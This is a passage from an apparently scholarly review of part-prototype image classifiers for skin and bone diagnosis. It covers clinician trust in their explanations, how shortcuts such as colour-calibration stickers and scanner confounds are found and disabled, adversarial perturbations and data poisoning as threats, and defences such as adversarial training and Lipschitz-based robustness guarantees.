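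More trust in a model is good only when the model is likely to be right about the case at hand. Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians trusted the classifier's uncertain diagnoses just as much as its confident ones, even when the display marked which were which. In the ultrasound study, clinicians who found the prototypes helpful gave more high and low confidence ratings, and fewer in the middle, after seeing the prototypes. Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that these clinicians were using the explanations to judge when to be sure. A useful explanation should help clinicians make that judgment, but an average trust score would not show whether it does.

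### Making wrong advice easier to reject

Nicolson and colleagues list several ways to improve how clinicians use a model's advice. Hospitals can tell clinicians beforehand how accurate the model is, train them to read its explanations, and design the display so that they must examine the explanation before accepting the answer. Earlier research suggests that this last measure reduces over-reliance.

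*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that goes further and leaves out the recommendation. It shows similar cases for each of the two possible diagnoses, and the doctor has to weigh one set against the other. For a suspicious mole, that would mean showing the most similar melanomas next to the most similar nevi. A retrieval system could do this with its existing archive, and a part-prototype network could show its best matches for both classes with equal prominence.

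If the classifier shows cases without recommending a diagnosis, doctors have no wrong advice to follow, though the choice of cases can still mislead them. They also lose the benefit of correct advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, almost all of the improvement came from the diagnosis without an explanation, which this design would withhold. The design therefore seems most promising where the classifier is no more accurate than the doctor, and least promising where it is much more accurate.

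### No test yet with prototypes for skin or bone X-rays

None of these studies gave part-prototype explanations to dermatologists or to doctors reading bone X-rays for fractures. The closest study for skin, by Gassner and colleagues, tested whole similar images, and the average reader would have done better by copying the most common label. For bone, two radiologists in Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' study rated prototypes from CT scans but did not use them to make diagnoses. Claims that ProtoPNet or PIP-Net would help these doctors therefore rely on evidence from lay volunteers or other organs, or on the opinion that the prototypes look sensible.

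Researchers could run a suitable trial with existing technology. They could randomly assign dermatologists to receive no advice, PIP-Net's diagnosis alone, or the diagnosis with its scoring sheet. Everyone would record a first opinion before seeing any advice. The lesions would have to include enough of the model's real mistakes, particularly melanomas it classifies as benign, to show whether the sheet helps doctors catch them. For fractures, the same design would need X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis for each image, which MURA's labels do not provide.

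## Shortcuts: finding and disabling features that have no medical meaning

Developers can also use prototypes to look for shortcuts in a classifier before any doctor relies on it. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data but have no medical bearing on the diagnosis. If a prototype shows a sticker or text, a person can recognise the shortcut and disable it.

### How a sticker comes to mean "benign"

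Some dermoscopy images in the ISIC archive show oval coloured stickers for calibrating colour. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive. Stickers appeared in 8,973 (46%) of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones.

In this collection, every image with a sticker is benign. A missing sticker is informative too, because 19.5% of the images without one are malignant, compared with 11.5% of all images. Training strengthens whatever features reduce the penalty for wrong answers, and a coloured oval sticker is probably much easier to detect than an uneven pigment network. Randomly chosen test images have the same pattern of stickers, so the shortcut improves the score on an ordinary test and goes undetected.

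To measure the effect of the stickers, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues trained an ordinary network, VGG16, and then used software to replace the stickers in benign test images with artificial skin. The share of these images that the network correctly classified as benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%.

Adding stickers harmed the network's performance more. The researchers pasted them into 361 malignant images, leaving out any in which the sticker overlapped the lesion. The share that the network classified as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Covering the same areas with artificial skin caused no such drop, so the stickers themselves caused the misclassifications.

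### Disabling the sticker prototypes in PIP-Net

Nauta and colleagues later used the same 361 images to test PIP-Net. They chose ISIC because earlier studies had reported the stickers, so the experiment shows whether people can correct a known shortcut, but not whether the prototypes would have revealed an unknown one.

They used existing outlines of the stickers to find the relevant prototypes. They tagged a prototype if at least 20% of the places where its presence score exceeded 0.1 overlapped a sticker, and this tagged 43 prototypes. Without the outlines, a person could have looked through all 119 prototypes with nonzero weights.

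The next step was to set the weights of the tagged prototypes to zero. Because PIP-Net's class score is a sum of presence scores multiplied by weights, the new score of class $k$ is

$$o'_k = o_k - \sum_{d \in T} p_d\, w_{dk}$$

where $T$ is the set of disabled prototypes. Suppose a small model produces this scoring sheet for a melanoma beside a sticker:

| Prototype | Presence score | Weight | Points for malignant | Points for benign |
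|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: part of the lesion | 0.8 | 5 (malignant) | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2: middle of a sticker | 1.0 | 6 (benign) | 0 | 6.0 |
| 3: edge of a sticker | 0.9 | 4 (benign) | 0 | 3.6 |
| 4: even skin | 0.5 | 2 (benign) | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Class score** | | | **4.0** | **10.6** |
| **Without Prototype 2** | | | **4.0** | **4.6** |
| **Without Prototypes 2 and 3** | | | **4.0** | **1.0** |

In one of Nauta and colleagues' examples, the model classified a melanoma image with a pasted sticker as benign until the researchers disabled both sticker prototypes. The benign score then fell from 271.7 to 0.2. The malignant score stayed at 48.1 because the model had already detected the evidence from the lesion, but the sticker prototypes had outweighed it.

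The table shows the share of test images that PIP-Net classified correctly before and after the edit:

| Test images | Original | 43 prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with stickers | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without stickers | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with pasted stickers | 9.1% | 65.7% |

When the 361 malignant lesions had stickers beside them, the original model recognised 33 and the edited model recognised 237. Overall accuracy on the ordinary test set fell slightly, because that set has no malignant images with stickers. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have rejected the edit.

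Disabling the 43 tagged prototypes was less precise than the edit in the worked example, because it also changed the results on images without stickers. On those images, the model detected eight more malignant lesions but also produced more false alarms, so some of the prototypes must have matched something other than stickers. This is possible under the 20% rule, since up to 80% of a tagged prototype's matches could lie away from any sticker.

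Pasting in stickers still reduced the share of malignant lesions that the edited model recognised, from 69.3% to 65.7%. This may be because some sticker prototypes fell below the 20% threshold. A prototype on the lesion could also respond to a nearby sticker, because one cell's vector can draw on much of the image.

Editing PIP-Net worked better than cleaning the training data did for VGG16. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues replaced every sticker in VGG16's training images with artificial skin and retrained the network. The retrained network recognised 83.9% of the malignant lesions, but only 51.2% after they pasted stickers into the images. The researchers suggest that the network responded unpredictably to stickers because they had become unfamiliar. PIP-Net was trained on images with stickers and had prototypes for them, so people could disable its response to them directly.

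### Is the hip model repaired or reduced?

Nauta and colleagues found the shortcut in the hip X-rays by noticing that 20 of the 42 fracture prototypes matched only the emergency-room view of immobile patients. Some of these images show the edge of the bed. Patients with a broken hip are often immobile, so the view predicts a fracture even when the bone in the picture is intact.

Disabling these 20 prototypes left no score for about half of the images with that view, so the model had relied entirely on those prototypes to classify them. In one example, the fracture score fell from 121.0 to 0.

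If those prototypes recognised only the view, the original model would have tended to report a fracture in any immobile patient, and the edit corrects that fault. A score of zero at least shows the radiologist that the model has found no usable evidence, but the hospital would have to make sure that nobody reads it as "no fracture".

However, a prototype may match only one view because bones look different from different angles, not because it recognises the view itself. Nauta and colleagues' ankle model, for example, had separate prototypes for the same healthy joint in front and side views. Some of the 20 hip prototypes may have shown real signs of fracture as seen from that angle. If so, the edit removed useful evidence for the patients most likely to need it.

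Nauta and colleagues could test whether a prototype reflects the fracture or only the view by comparing how strongly it matches broken and intact hips within that one view. A stronger match to broken hips would show that it contains information about the fracture. They report neither this comparison nor the accuracy of the edited hip model, so nobody can yet tell how much of the edit removed shortcuts rather than useful information about fractures.

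### Scanners, priority orders and ink

A hip X-ray contains many such clues. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). From the image alone, their networks identified the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00). They also predicted whether a doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (AUC 0.79) about as well as they predicted fractures (AUC 0.78).

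The circumstances of the X-ray, without the picture, predicted fractures better than the picture did, with an AUC of 0.89. To see how much the image model depended on such facts, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were alike in more and more respects:

| Fracture and non-fracture cases matched by | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
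| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient data, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient data and hospital data, such as scanner and priority | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) is no better than guessing. The model had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and how the hospital handles those patients, but almost nothing about the fractures themselves.

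Badgeley and colleagues repeated this test on an earlier hip model by Gale and colleagues, and it passed, with an AUC of 0.99 on both random and matched cases. They had fewer variables to match in that dataset, so the test was easier to pass. But the model was also far more accurate to begin with, and when a model can detect most fractures directly, information about the scanner or the order improves its predictions less.

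A shortcut of this kind can make a model less useful to a doctor even if it also works on new patients. The doctor already knows that the patient fell and cannot walk. If the model's score partly reflects the same facts, a doctor who treats the score as independent evidence counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on both reached 0.86, a small but significant difference. As a second opinion, a hip model that responds only to bone may therefore be better than one that is more accurate by itself.

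In dermoscopy, a shortcut can cause false alarms as well as missed cancers. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) examined how the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin affects a neural network's diagnoses, using three image sets of 130 lesions each. According to Healio's news report on the study, *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly reduced its specificity. This is probably because doctors mark the lesions they find suspicious, so ink and melanoma occur together in training images. The network was approved as a medical device in Europe, so the problem is not limited to research models.

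Rulers may be another shortcut, because they appear more often beside malignant lesions in ISIC. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues found that replacing part of a ruler with artificial skin lowered the predicted probability of cancer in a few test images.

### Teaching a network to forget

Setting a weight to zero doesn't change the other weights or what the network has learned. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoPDebug, a method designed for ProtoPNet that retrains the network instead.

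In each round, a person sees every prototype on the training images that match it most strongly. If it marks something irrelevant, the software cuts out that area and adds its vector to a set of forbidden examples, $F_y$, for class $y$. The person can also mark good prototypes, which go into a set of valid examples, $V_y$. Training then continues with two additional loss terms:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y} \max_{p \in P_y,\, f \in F_y} \text{sim}(p, f), \qquad L_{\text{remember}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y} \min_{p \in P_y,\, u \in V_y} \text{sim}(p, u)$$

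Here $v$ is the number of classes and sim is ProtoPNet's similarity. In each class, the forgetting loss penalises the prototype that most resembles a forbidden example. The remembering loss uses the weakest match between a prototype and a valid example, and training strengthens that match.

Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug by adding coloured squares to the training photographs of three out of five bird species. A square is irrelevant wherever it appears, so one correction applies to every image. With one forbidden example per square, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a network trained on clean photographs. Another method, which requires people to outline the relevant pixels, performed worse even with outlines for every training image.

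When one shortcut is removed, the network can learn another. In photographs with natural backgrounds, the network stopped using a prototype of tree branches but then learned one of a chain that also appeared with the same species. The user accepted all the prototypes only after two rounds of corrections.

Bontempelli and colleagues also tried ProtoPDebug on chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. Networks are known to rely on annotations and other traces of how these images were made. After several rounds, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, rose from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from other sources. The gain is large, but the final score is still poor, since labelling every test image "COVID" would give 0.51 if the F1 score refers to the COVID class.

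Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues added an online experiment with laypeople to the published version of the paper, which confirmed that the feedback is easy to give. Medical prototypes may be harder to judge than coloured squares or branches.

### Choosing among equally good models

Proto-RSet, described in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), avoids retraining the network. It keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and looks for all the sets of last-layer weights that perform almost equally well, which together are called a Rashomon set.

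Let $w^*$ be the best weights and $\ell$ the loss on the training data. Near $w^*$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^T H (w - w^*)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit $\theta$ form an ellipsoid around $w^*$. Removing prototype $j$ means finding a point in the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. It follows from the formula that such a point exists only if

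$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}} \leq \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

The term $(H^{-1})_{jj}$ is large when other prototypes can replace prototype $j$, so a redundant prototype is easy to remove. The other weights adjust to compensate. In one bird classifier, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If no suitable point exists, the software reports that the prototype cannot be removed within the limit.

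Donnelly and colleagues trained a bird classifier on photographs in which 100 of the 200 species had coloured squares, and asked 31 online participants to remove every prototype that showed only a square. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes. Donnelly and colleagues then applied the same removals with other methods:

| Method | Average computing time | Average change in accuracy |
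|---|---|---|
| Setting the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 points |
| Setting them to zero and retraining the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Retraining the last layer was almost as accurate as Proto-RSet, but the version in the table only penalises the removed prototypes' weights, so some of those prototypes regained influence. A separate test removed prototypes at random. In that test, strictly excluding them and refitting the remaining weights also preserved accuracy, but took longer than Proto-RSet.

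Donnelly and colleagues also edited a ProtoPNet trained on HAM10000 skin images. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of these with Proto-RSet raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to Proto-RSet, the tenth, which seemed to show something irrelevant, could not be removed. When they forced its removal, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

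This warning could also mean that the model depends on a shortcut, though they present it as protection against an unreasonable request. The limit $\theta$ applies to the loss on the training data, where a shortcut works. The more a model depends on a shortcut, the more its training loss rises when the shortcut is removed, and the more likely Proto-RSet is to report that the prototype must stay. The drop to 57.9% does not rule this out, because the test images may contain the same shortcut. Developers who get this warning about a suspicious prototype should test the model on images without the suspected feature before keeping the prototype.

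### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) proposed a repair for ordinary networks that doesn't require identifying individual features. The developer keeps the convolutional layers fixed and refits the last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For this to work, the network must already have learned the relevant features alongside the irrelevant ones. PIP-Net evidently had, since it still classified nearly all benign images with stickers correctly after the edit.

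A suitable set for the stickers would show them equally often beside benign and malignant lesions. Nauta and colleagues' ISIC images include no malignant lesions with stickers, so a developer would have to paste stickers in or take new photographs. Last-layer retraining also requires the developer to know about the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst-affected group of images but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

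Nauta and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining the two approaches by disabling the sticker prototypes and then refitting PIP-Net's remaining weights. This might recover some of the accuracy on benign lesions that their edit lost.

### Shortcuts that a prototype does not show

Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović (2025) note in *PiPViT*, a study of retinal images, that PIP-Net remains prone to shortcut learning. PIP-Net's prototypes can make a shortcut visible, but someone still has to recognise it. Anyone can recognise a sticker, but the hip prototype that marked the joint above many fractures is harder to judge. Even with a trauma surgeon's help, Nauta and colleagues could not determine what it had learned.

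A shortcut can also be spread over many prototypes. In benign images with stickers, the average number of relevant prototypes fell from 13.6 to 2.6 after the edit, so about 11 prototypes per image had responded at least partly to the sticker. Disabling only the most prominent few might leave enough benign points to outweigh the evidence for melanoma. A simple way to check for remaining influence is to paste the suspected object into test images, as Nauta and colleagues did.

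Correia and colleagues used lesion masks during training to keep prototypes on the lesion. The masks can prevent prototypes of stickers or rulers, but they protect less well against ink that crosses the lesion, and not at all against a difference in colour or sharpness that affects the whole photograph.

Such differences are the hardest shortcuts to find. In Badgeley and colleagues' X-rays, the scanner accounted for more of the variation between images than anything else. If an emergency room has its own scanner, a prototype could show a normal-looking hip joint but match strongly only in images from that scanner. A radiologist looking at the prototype would see no reason to disable it. Hoffmann and colleagues' bird networks learned to use traces of image compression, even though their prototypes showed heads and wings.

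Developers therefore have to use measurements to find these shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of methods for detecting shortcuts in the vectors that networks compute from medical images. Badgeley and colleagues' matched test sets can show that a model depends on the scanner, if the hospital recorded which scanner took each image. With a part-prototype network, developers could also compare each prototype's presence scores between scanners, among patients with the same diagnosis. Prototypes whose scores differ greatly would be worth investigating, even if their pictures look medically sensible.

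## Altered images, tampered training data and tampered models

Stickers and scanner differences mislead a classifier by accident, but people can also mislead one on purpose by altering the images it receives, the data it learns from, or the model file itself.

### Who could attack, and with what access

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) argues that American healthcare gives several parties a financial reason to influence a diagnostic model. A clinic earns more if the model's output indicates that a procedure is necessary, and an insurer pays less if it does not. A company testing a cancer drug gains if a model's measurements show that tumours have shrunk. These parties already handle the images, so they could alter them without breaking into a computer system.

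| Attacker | Access | What the attacker could change | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or insurer with a billing motive | Images on their way to the classifier | The diagnosis of chosen patients | A record of each image made at capture |
| Intruder in a hospital's image archive | Stored images | The diagnosis of any patient in the archive | Access controls and the same record |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Some training images and labels | Every model trained on the dataset | Data provenance |
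| Supplier of a pretrained model | The model's weights | Every product built on the model | Retraining from trusted data |

An attacker who has the model file can calculate how the model will respond to any change to an image. Without the file, an attacker can train a similar model, find changes that mislead it, and hope they also mislead the original. Finlayson and colleagues point out that most medical image models use one of a few standard architectures, which makes a similar model easier to build.

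In March 2019, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) wrote that such attacks had not yet had a significant impact outside research. However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Small changes can have a large effect because a network's score depends on many pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changed each value just enough to lower the melanoma score by 0.00002, the score would fall by about 3 points, and a melanoma probability of 95% would drop to 48%. Random noise seldom does this because its effects on the score largely cancel out.

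Finlayson and colleagues measured the effect on networks that diagnosed melanoma in ISIC images and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The "similar model" in the table is a separately trained network with the same layers. The table shows the share of images that the networks diagnosed correctly:

| Test images | Dermoscopy | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.6% | 94.9% |
| Invisible change, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% |
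| Invisible change, attacker has a similar model | 37.9% | 15.1% |
| Visible patch taken from a real image | 67.5% | 92.1% |
| Visible adversarial patch, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% |
| Visible adversarial patch, attacker has a similar model | 1.4% | 9.7% |

With access to the model, the researchers reversed every diagnosis, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%. A high confidence score therefore doesn't show that an image is genuine. Even without access to the model, they reduced accuracy to well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

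Later tests on skin images confirm the weakness, but the size of the effect varies. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that accuracy under attack fell to 27.6% for a vision transformer, 54.4% for VGG16 and 70.0% for ResNet-50. Finlayson and colleagues had reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0%, so these percentages apply to a particular model, dataset and attack, not to a type of network in general.

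High accuracy on ordinary images does not protect a model from attack. In *CAMEO* (2026), a study with 342 test images of skin conditions, the model that was most accurate on ordinary images fell from 84.8% to 8.5% accuracy after a small change. A less accurate model still got only 27.2% right under the same attack. *CAMEO* attributes the difference to shortcuts and suggests that the more accurate model relied on fine detail in the background. If so, removing shortcuts might also make a classifier harder to attack, but the experiment does not establish that shortcuts caused the difference.

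Attacks can also alter an X-ray with an image generator rather than add faint noise. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), such changes substantially altered the classifiers' predictions, although clinicians often judged that the diagnostic content was unchanged. In the remaining cases, the generator may have changed the apparent disease, and a different prediction could then be correct. These X-ray results all come from chests, so they don't measure error rates for fractures or joint disease.

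### Patches and physical changes

A person can easily see a patch, but Finlayson and colleagues designed each one to work on any image, so an attacker doesn't need to alter every file separately. They suggest that someone could fix a patch to a camera lens, which would alter the image before the hospital's software received it.

That suggestion remains hypothetical, because the researchers added their patches digitally. A printed patch would also have to survive changes in focus, lighting and colour. Outside medicine, researchers have misled image classifiers with physical objects, and Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical images may be easier targets because their positioning and exposure are standardised. That argument still needs to be tested with a real dermatoscope or X-ray machine.

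The patches from real images show how much of the effect comes from adding any foreign object. Adding one reduced accuracy by 20 points on dermoscopy images but by less than 3 on chest X-rays. Some of the damage in dermoscopy therefore did not require a specially designed patch, perhaps because covering part of a mole hides evidence or introduces the colours of another lesion.

### Changing the explanation but not the diagnosis

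An attacker could also change the reasons the doctor sees without changing the diagnosis. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested this on the digit classifier of Li and colleagues, which labels an image using a weighted sum of its distances to 15 prototypes.

In one example, the nearest prototype to a handwritten 2 was also a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the alteration, the network still classified the image as a 2, but the nearest prototype was now a 0, at 0.94, and the nearest prototype of a 2 was at 1.12. Across the test set, the altered digits were about as far from the prototypes of the right digit as from those of the closest wrong digit.

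This is possible because many different sets of distances produce the same winning sum. The network's designers could regard the fixed weights in its last layer as a stable explanation, but the distances in the sum are not stable. Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in another type of self-explaining network, where the features for an altered image of a 9 came to resemble those of a 2.

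After such a change, a dermatologist might reasonably reject a correct diagnosis of melanoma because the pictures supporting it show harmless moles. Zheng and colleagues tested this only on images of digits, but Hoffmann and colleagues moved ProtoPNet's matches on bird photographs in a similar way.

### Does an attacker have simpler options?

Someone who can alter medical images can usually do harm without knowing anything about neural networks. An intruder in the archive could delete a scan or swap two patients' images, and a dishonest doctor could write a false diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. The case shows that billing is a real motive for fraud, but that fraud on this scale did not require adversarial examples.

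Finlayson and colleagues reply that insurers may respond to such fraud by requiring a classifier to confirm each diagnosis. A dishonest clinic would then need the classifier to give the false diagnosis. The clinic could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma, but skin photographs and X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could detect that the image does not match the patient or has been submitted before. An adversarial change to the patient's own image leaves those individual features in place. If the clinic chose only borderline lesions, a human reviewer would also find it hard to say that the diagnosis was wrong.

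Fraudsters can now also use image generators. *Leveraging Vision Attention Transformers for Detection of Artificially Synthesized Dermoscopic Lesion Deepfakes* describes how someone could turn a picture of a harmless lesion into one of an advanced cancer to support an insurance claim. Such a picture could mislead the insurer's doctor as well as its software, which makes it more useful to a fraudster than an invisible change. However, examining the patient would expose the fake, whereas it might not settle a dispute over a borderline mole.

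The objection is therefore convincing when the attacker is an intruder who wants to harm a patient, but less so when it is a party that submits images to an automated check. The risk is greatest when a classifier's output determines payment or treatment and nobody examines the patient independently. A dermatologist who uses the same classifier as a second opinion can still examine the patient.

### Training on altered images

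The most common technical defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on correctly labelled altered images. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, it raised the vision transformer's accuracy on altered skin images from 27.6% to 90.0%. However, the study tried only one kind of attack, and a model that learns to resist one kind can remain vulnerable to others.

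The results were much worse on chest X-rays. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, the best adversarial training brought the AUC under attack to only 0.54, barely better than guessing. None of the defences restored the classifier's performance to its level on unaltered images.

Defences are often less effective than first reported. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites a project that tested 49 published defences with a stronger set of attacks. All but one had lower accuracy under attack than originally reported, and for eight the drop was more than 30 points. Khan and colleagues also found that a badly designed attack in their own early experiments had made their model seem much more robust than it was.

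Making a classifier robust to altered images often lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones, as happened when Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on altered images of birds. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical conundrum, because protection against a few attacks may cause mistakes for other patients. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on ordinary images and 0% on altered ones, and adversarial training changes these to 85% and 60%. If all mistakes are equally serious, the training reduces total mistakes only when more than about one image in 13 is altered. A hospital that expects fewer attacks would do better to prevent people from altering its images.

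### A guarantee for nearest-prototype classifiers

Testing can show only that particular attacks fail, whereas a guarantee has to cover every change up to a certain size. Such a guarantee is possible for a simple kind of prototype classifier.

A nearest-prototype classifier gives an image the label of the closest prototype and ignores all the others. Let $d^+$ be the distance from the image's vector to that prototype, and $d^-$ the distance to the closest prototype with a different label. Suppose an attacker moves the image's vector by a distance $r$. Since a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, the distance to any fixed point changes by at most $r$. The old winner is then at most $d^+ + r$ away, and every rival is at least $d^- - r$ away. The label stays the same as long as

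$$d^+ + r < d^- - r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < \frac{d^- - d^+}{2}$$

The label therefore stays the same after any shift smaller than half the gap between the two distances. If the distances are 2 and 3, the limit is 0.5. A shift of 0.4 would at worst change them to 2.4 and 2.6, which leaves the label unchanged. No larger limit would be safe in every case, because a vector on the line between the two prototypes would be equally far from both after a shift of 0.5 towards the farther one.

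The guarantee means that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the classifier misclassifies a melanoma as a nevus, the same calculation gives the distance the vector can move and still be classified as a nevus.

### From latent space back to the image

The limit applies to vectors in latent space, but an attacker changes pixels. An ordinary network can turn a tiny change in the picture into a large shift of the vector. To carry the guarantee over to the image, the network must have a known limit $L$ on how much it stretches distances. For an image $x$ and any altered version $x'$, this means

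$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \leq L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns images into vectors. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Khan and colleagues prove that if the classifier tolerates shifts up to $\epsilon$ in latent space, the whole model tolerates changes up to $\epsilon / L$ in the image. The proof takes one step, since a change no larger than $\epsilon / L$ can move the vector by at most $L \cdot \epsilon / L = \epsilon$. With a limit of 0.5 in latent space and $L = 5$, the model tolerates a change of 0.1 in the image.

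The limit in the example is a very small change for a medical image. A screen typically distinguishes 256 levels of each colour between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Changing all 150,528 values by one level, which nobody would notice, adds up to a distance of about 1.5, or 15 times the limit. A useful guarantee therefore requires a network that separates the diagnoses clearly but barely amplifies small differences between images.

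Lowering $L$ alone does not achieve this. If the network shrinks all distances in latent space, the gap between the prototypes shrinks too, and the ratio $\epsilon / L$ stays the same. A network that maps every image to the same vector would be perfectly stable but useless for diagnosis.

### What training for stability achieved

Khan and colleagues tried to limit the stretching during training. Their software makes a noisy copy of each training image and adds a penalty if the two vectors are further apart than $L$ allows. They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and photographs of ten kinds of object (Imagenette). For each dataset, the table compares nearest-prototype classifiers with and without the penalty:

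| Result | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, without penalty | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary accuracy, with penalty | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Average change needed to reverse a label, without penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Average change needed to reverse a label, with penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Training pairs that still exceeded the limit | 25% | 95% | 55% |

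The method worked well on digits. A separate attack reduced the accuracy of every model without the penalty to almost 0%, while the prototype classifier with the penalty kept an accuracy of about 52.9%. On colour images, the benefit was much smaller and varied with the type of attack. On Imagenette, the penalty reduced ordinary accuracy by 9 points, and the change needed to reverse a label increased only by an amount within the normal variation between runs.

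Even without the penalty, the nearest-prototype classifier generally resisted attacks better than two other final layers that used the same vectors, so the prototypes themselves seem to have helped. This is encouraging for case-based classifiers, although Khan and colleagues used one whole-image prototype per class, a much simpler design than those built for skin and bone images.

Khan and colleagues stress that their robustness results are empirical, not guaranteed. The theorem is valid, but its condition is not met because many pairs of images still exceeded the limit. Checking random copies can miss a worse direction that an attacker might find, and calculating the true limit is generally impractical for deep networks. Khan and colleagues did not test medical images, but the drop in accuracy from digits to small photographs suggests that dermoscopy images and radiographs, which are larger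 and more detailed, would also be difficult.

### Why ProtoPNet does not inherit the guarantee

ProtoPNet has no known limit on stretching, and Khan and colleagues say this is why it loses the guarantee. Even with such a limit, there would be a second obstacle, because ProtoPNet adds up the similarities to all prototypes instead of choosing the label of the nearest one.

The table shows a small ProtoPNet in which each prototype gives points only to its own class. The two nevus prototypes are duplicates, and an attacker moves the matching patch's vector 0.4 away from the melanoma prototypes and towards the nevus prototypes. The points follow ProtoPNet's similarity formula:

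| Prototype | Distance before | Points before | Distance after | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma 1 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| Melanoma 2 | 6.0 | 0.03 | 6.4 | 0.02 |
| Nevus 1 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| Nevus 2 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| **Melanoma total** | | **0.25** | | **0.18** |
| **Nevus total** | | **0.21** | | **0.28** |

Melanoma 1 is still the nearest prototype, so a nearest-prototype classifier would keep its diagnosis of melanoma. The half-gap rule guarantees this for any shift below 0.5. ProtoPNet changes its diagnosis to nevus because the two nevus prototypes together now outweigh Melanoma 1.

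Developers could calculate a different limit for ProtoPNet. If no patch vector moves by more than $r$, the best-match distance to each prototype changes by at most $r$. Software could therefore increase every distance for the predicted class by $r$, reduce all the others by $r$, and check whether the predicted class still scores highest. In the example, it does so only for values of $r$ up to about 0.12. To guarantee the prediction for an altered image, developers would still need a reliable limit on how far a change in the image can move each patch vector. PIP-Net does not measure distances to prototypes, so it would need a different calculation.

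### Poisoned data and hidden behaviour

An attacker who can change the training data can make a model err without altering any patient's image. In this attack, known as data poisoning, false examples can teach the network false rules. Mislabelled images may make the model less accurate overall, or they may cause errors mainly for one type of lesion. A few deliberately wrong labels would be hard to notice among the honest errors in a dataset such as MURA, where a radiologist's new labels often disagreed with the originals.

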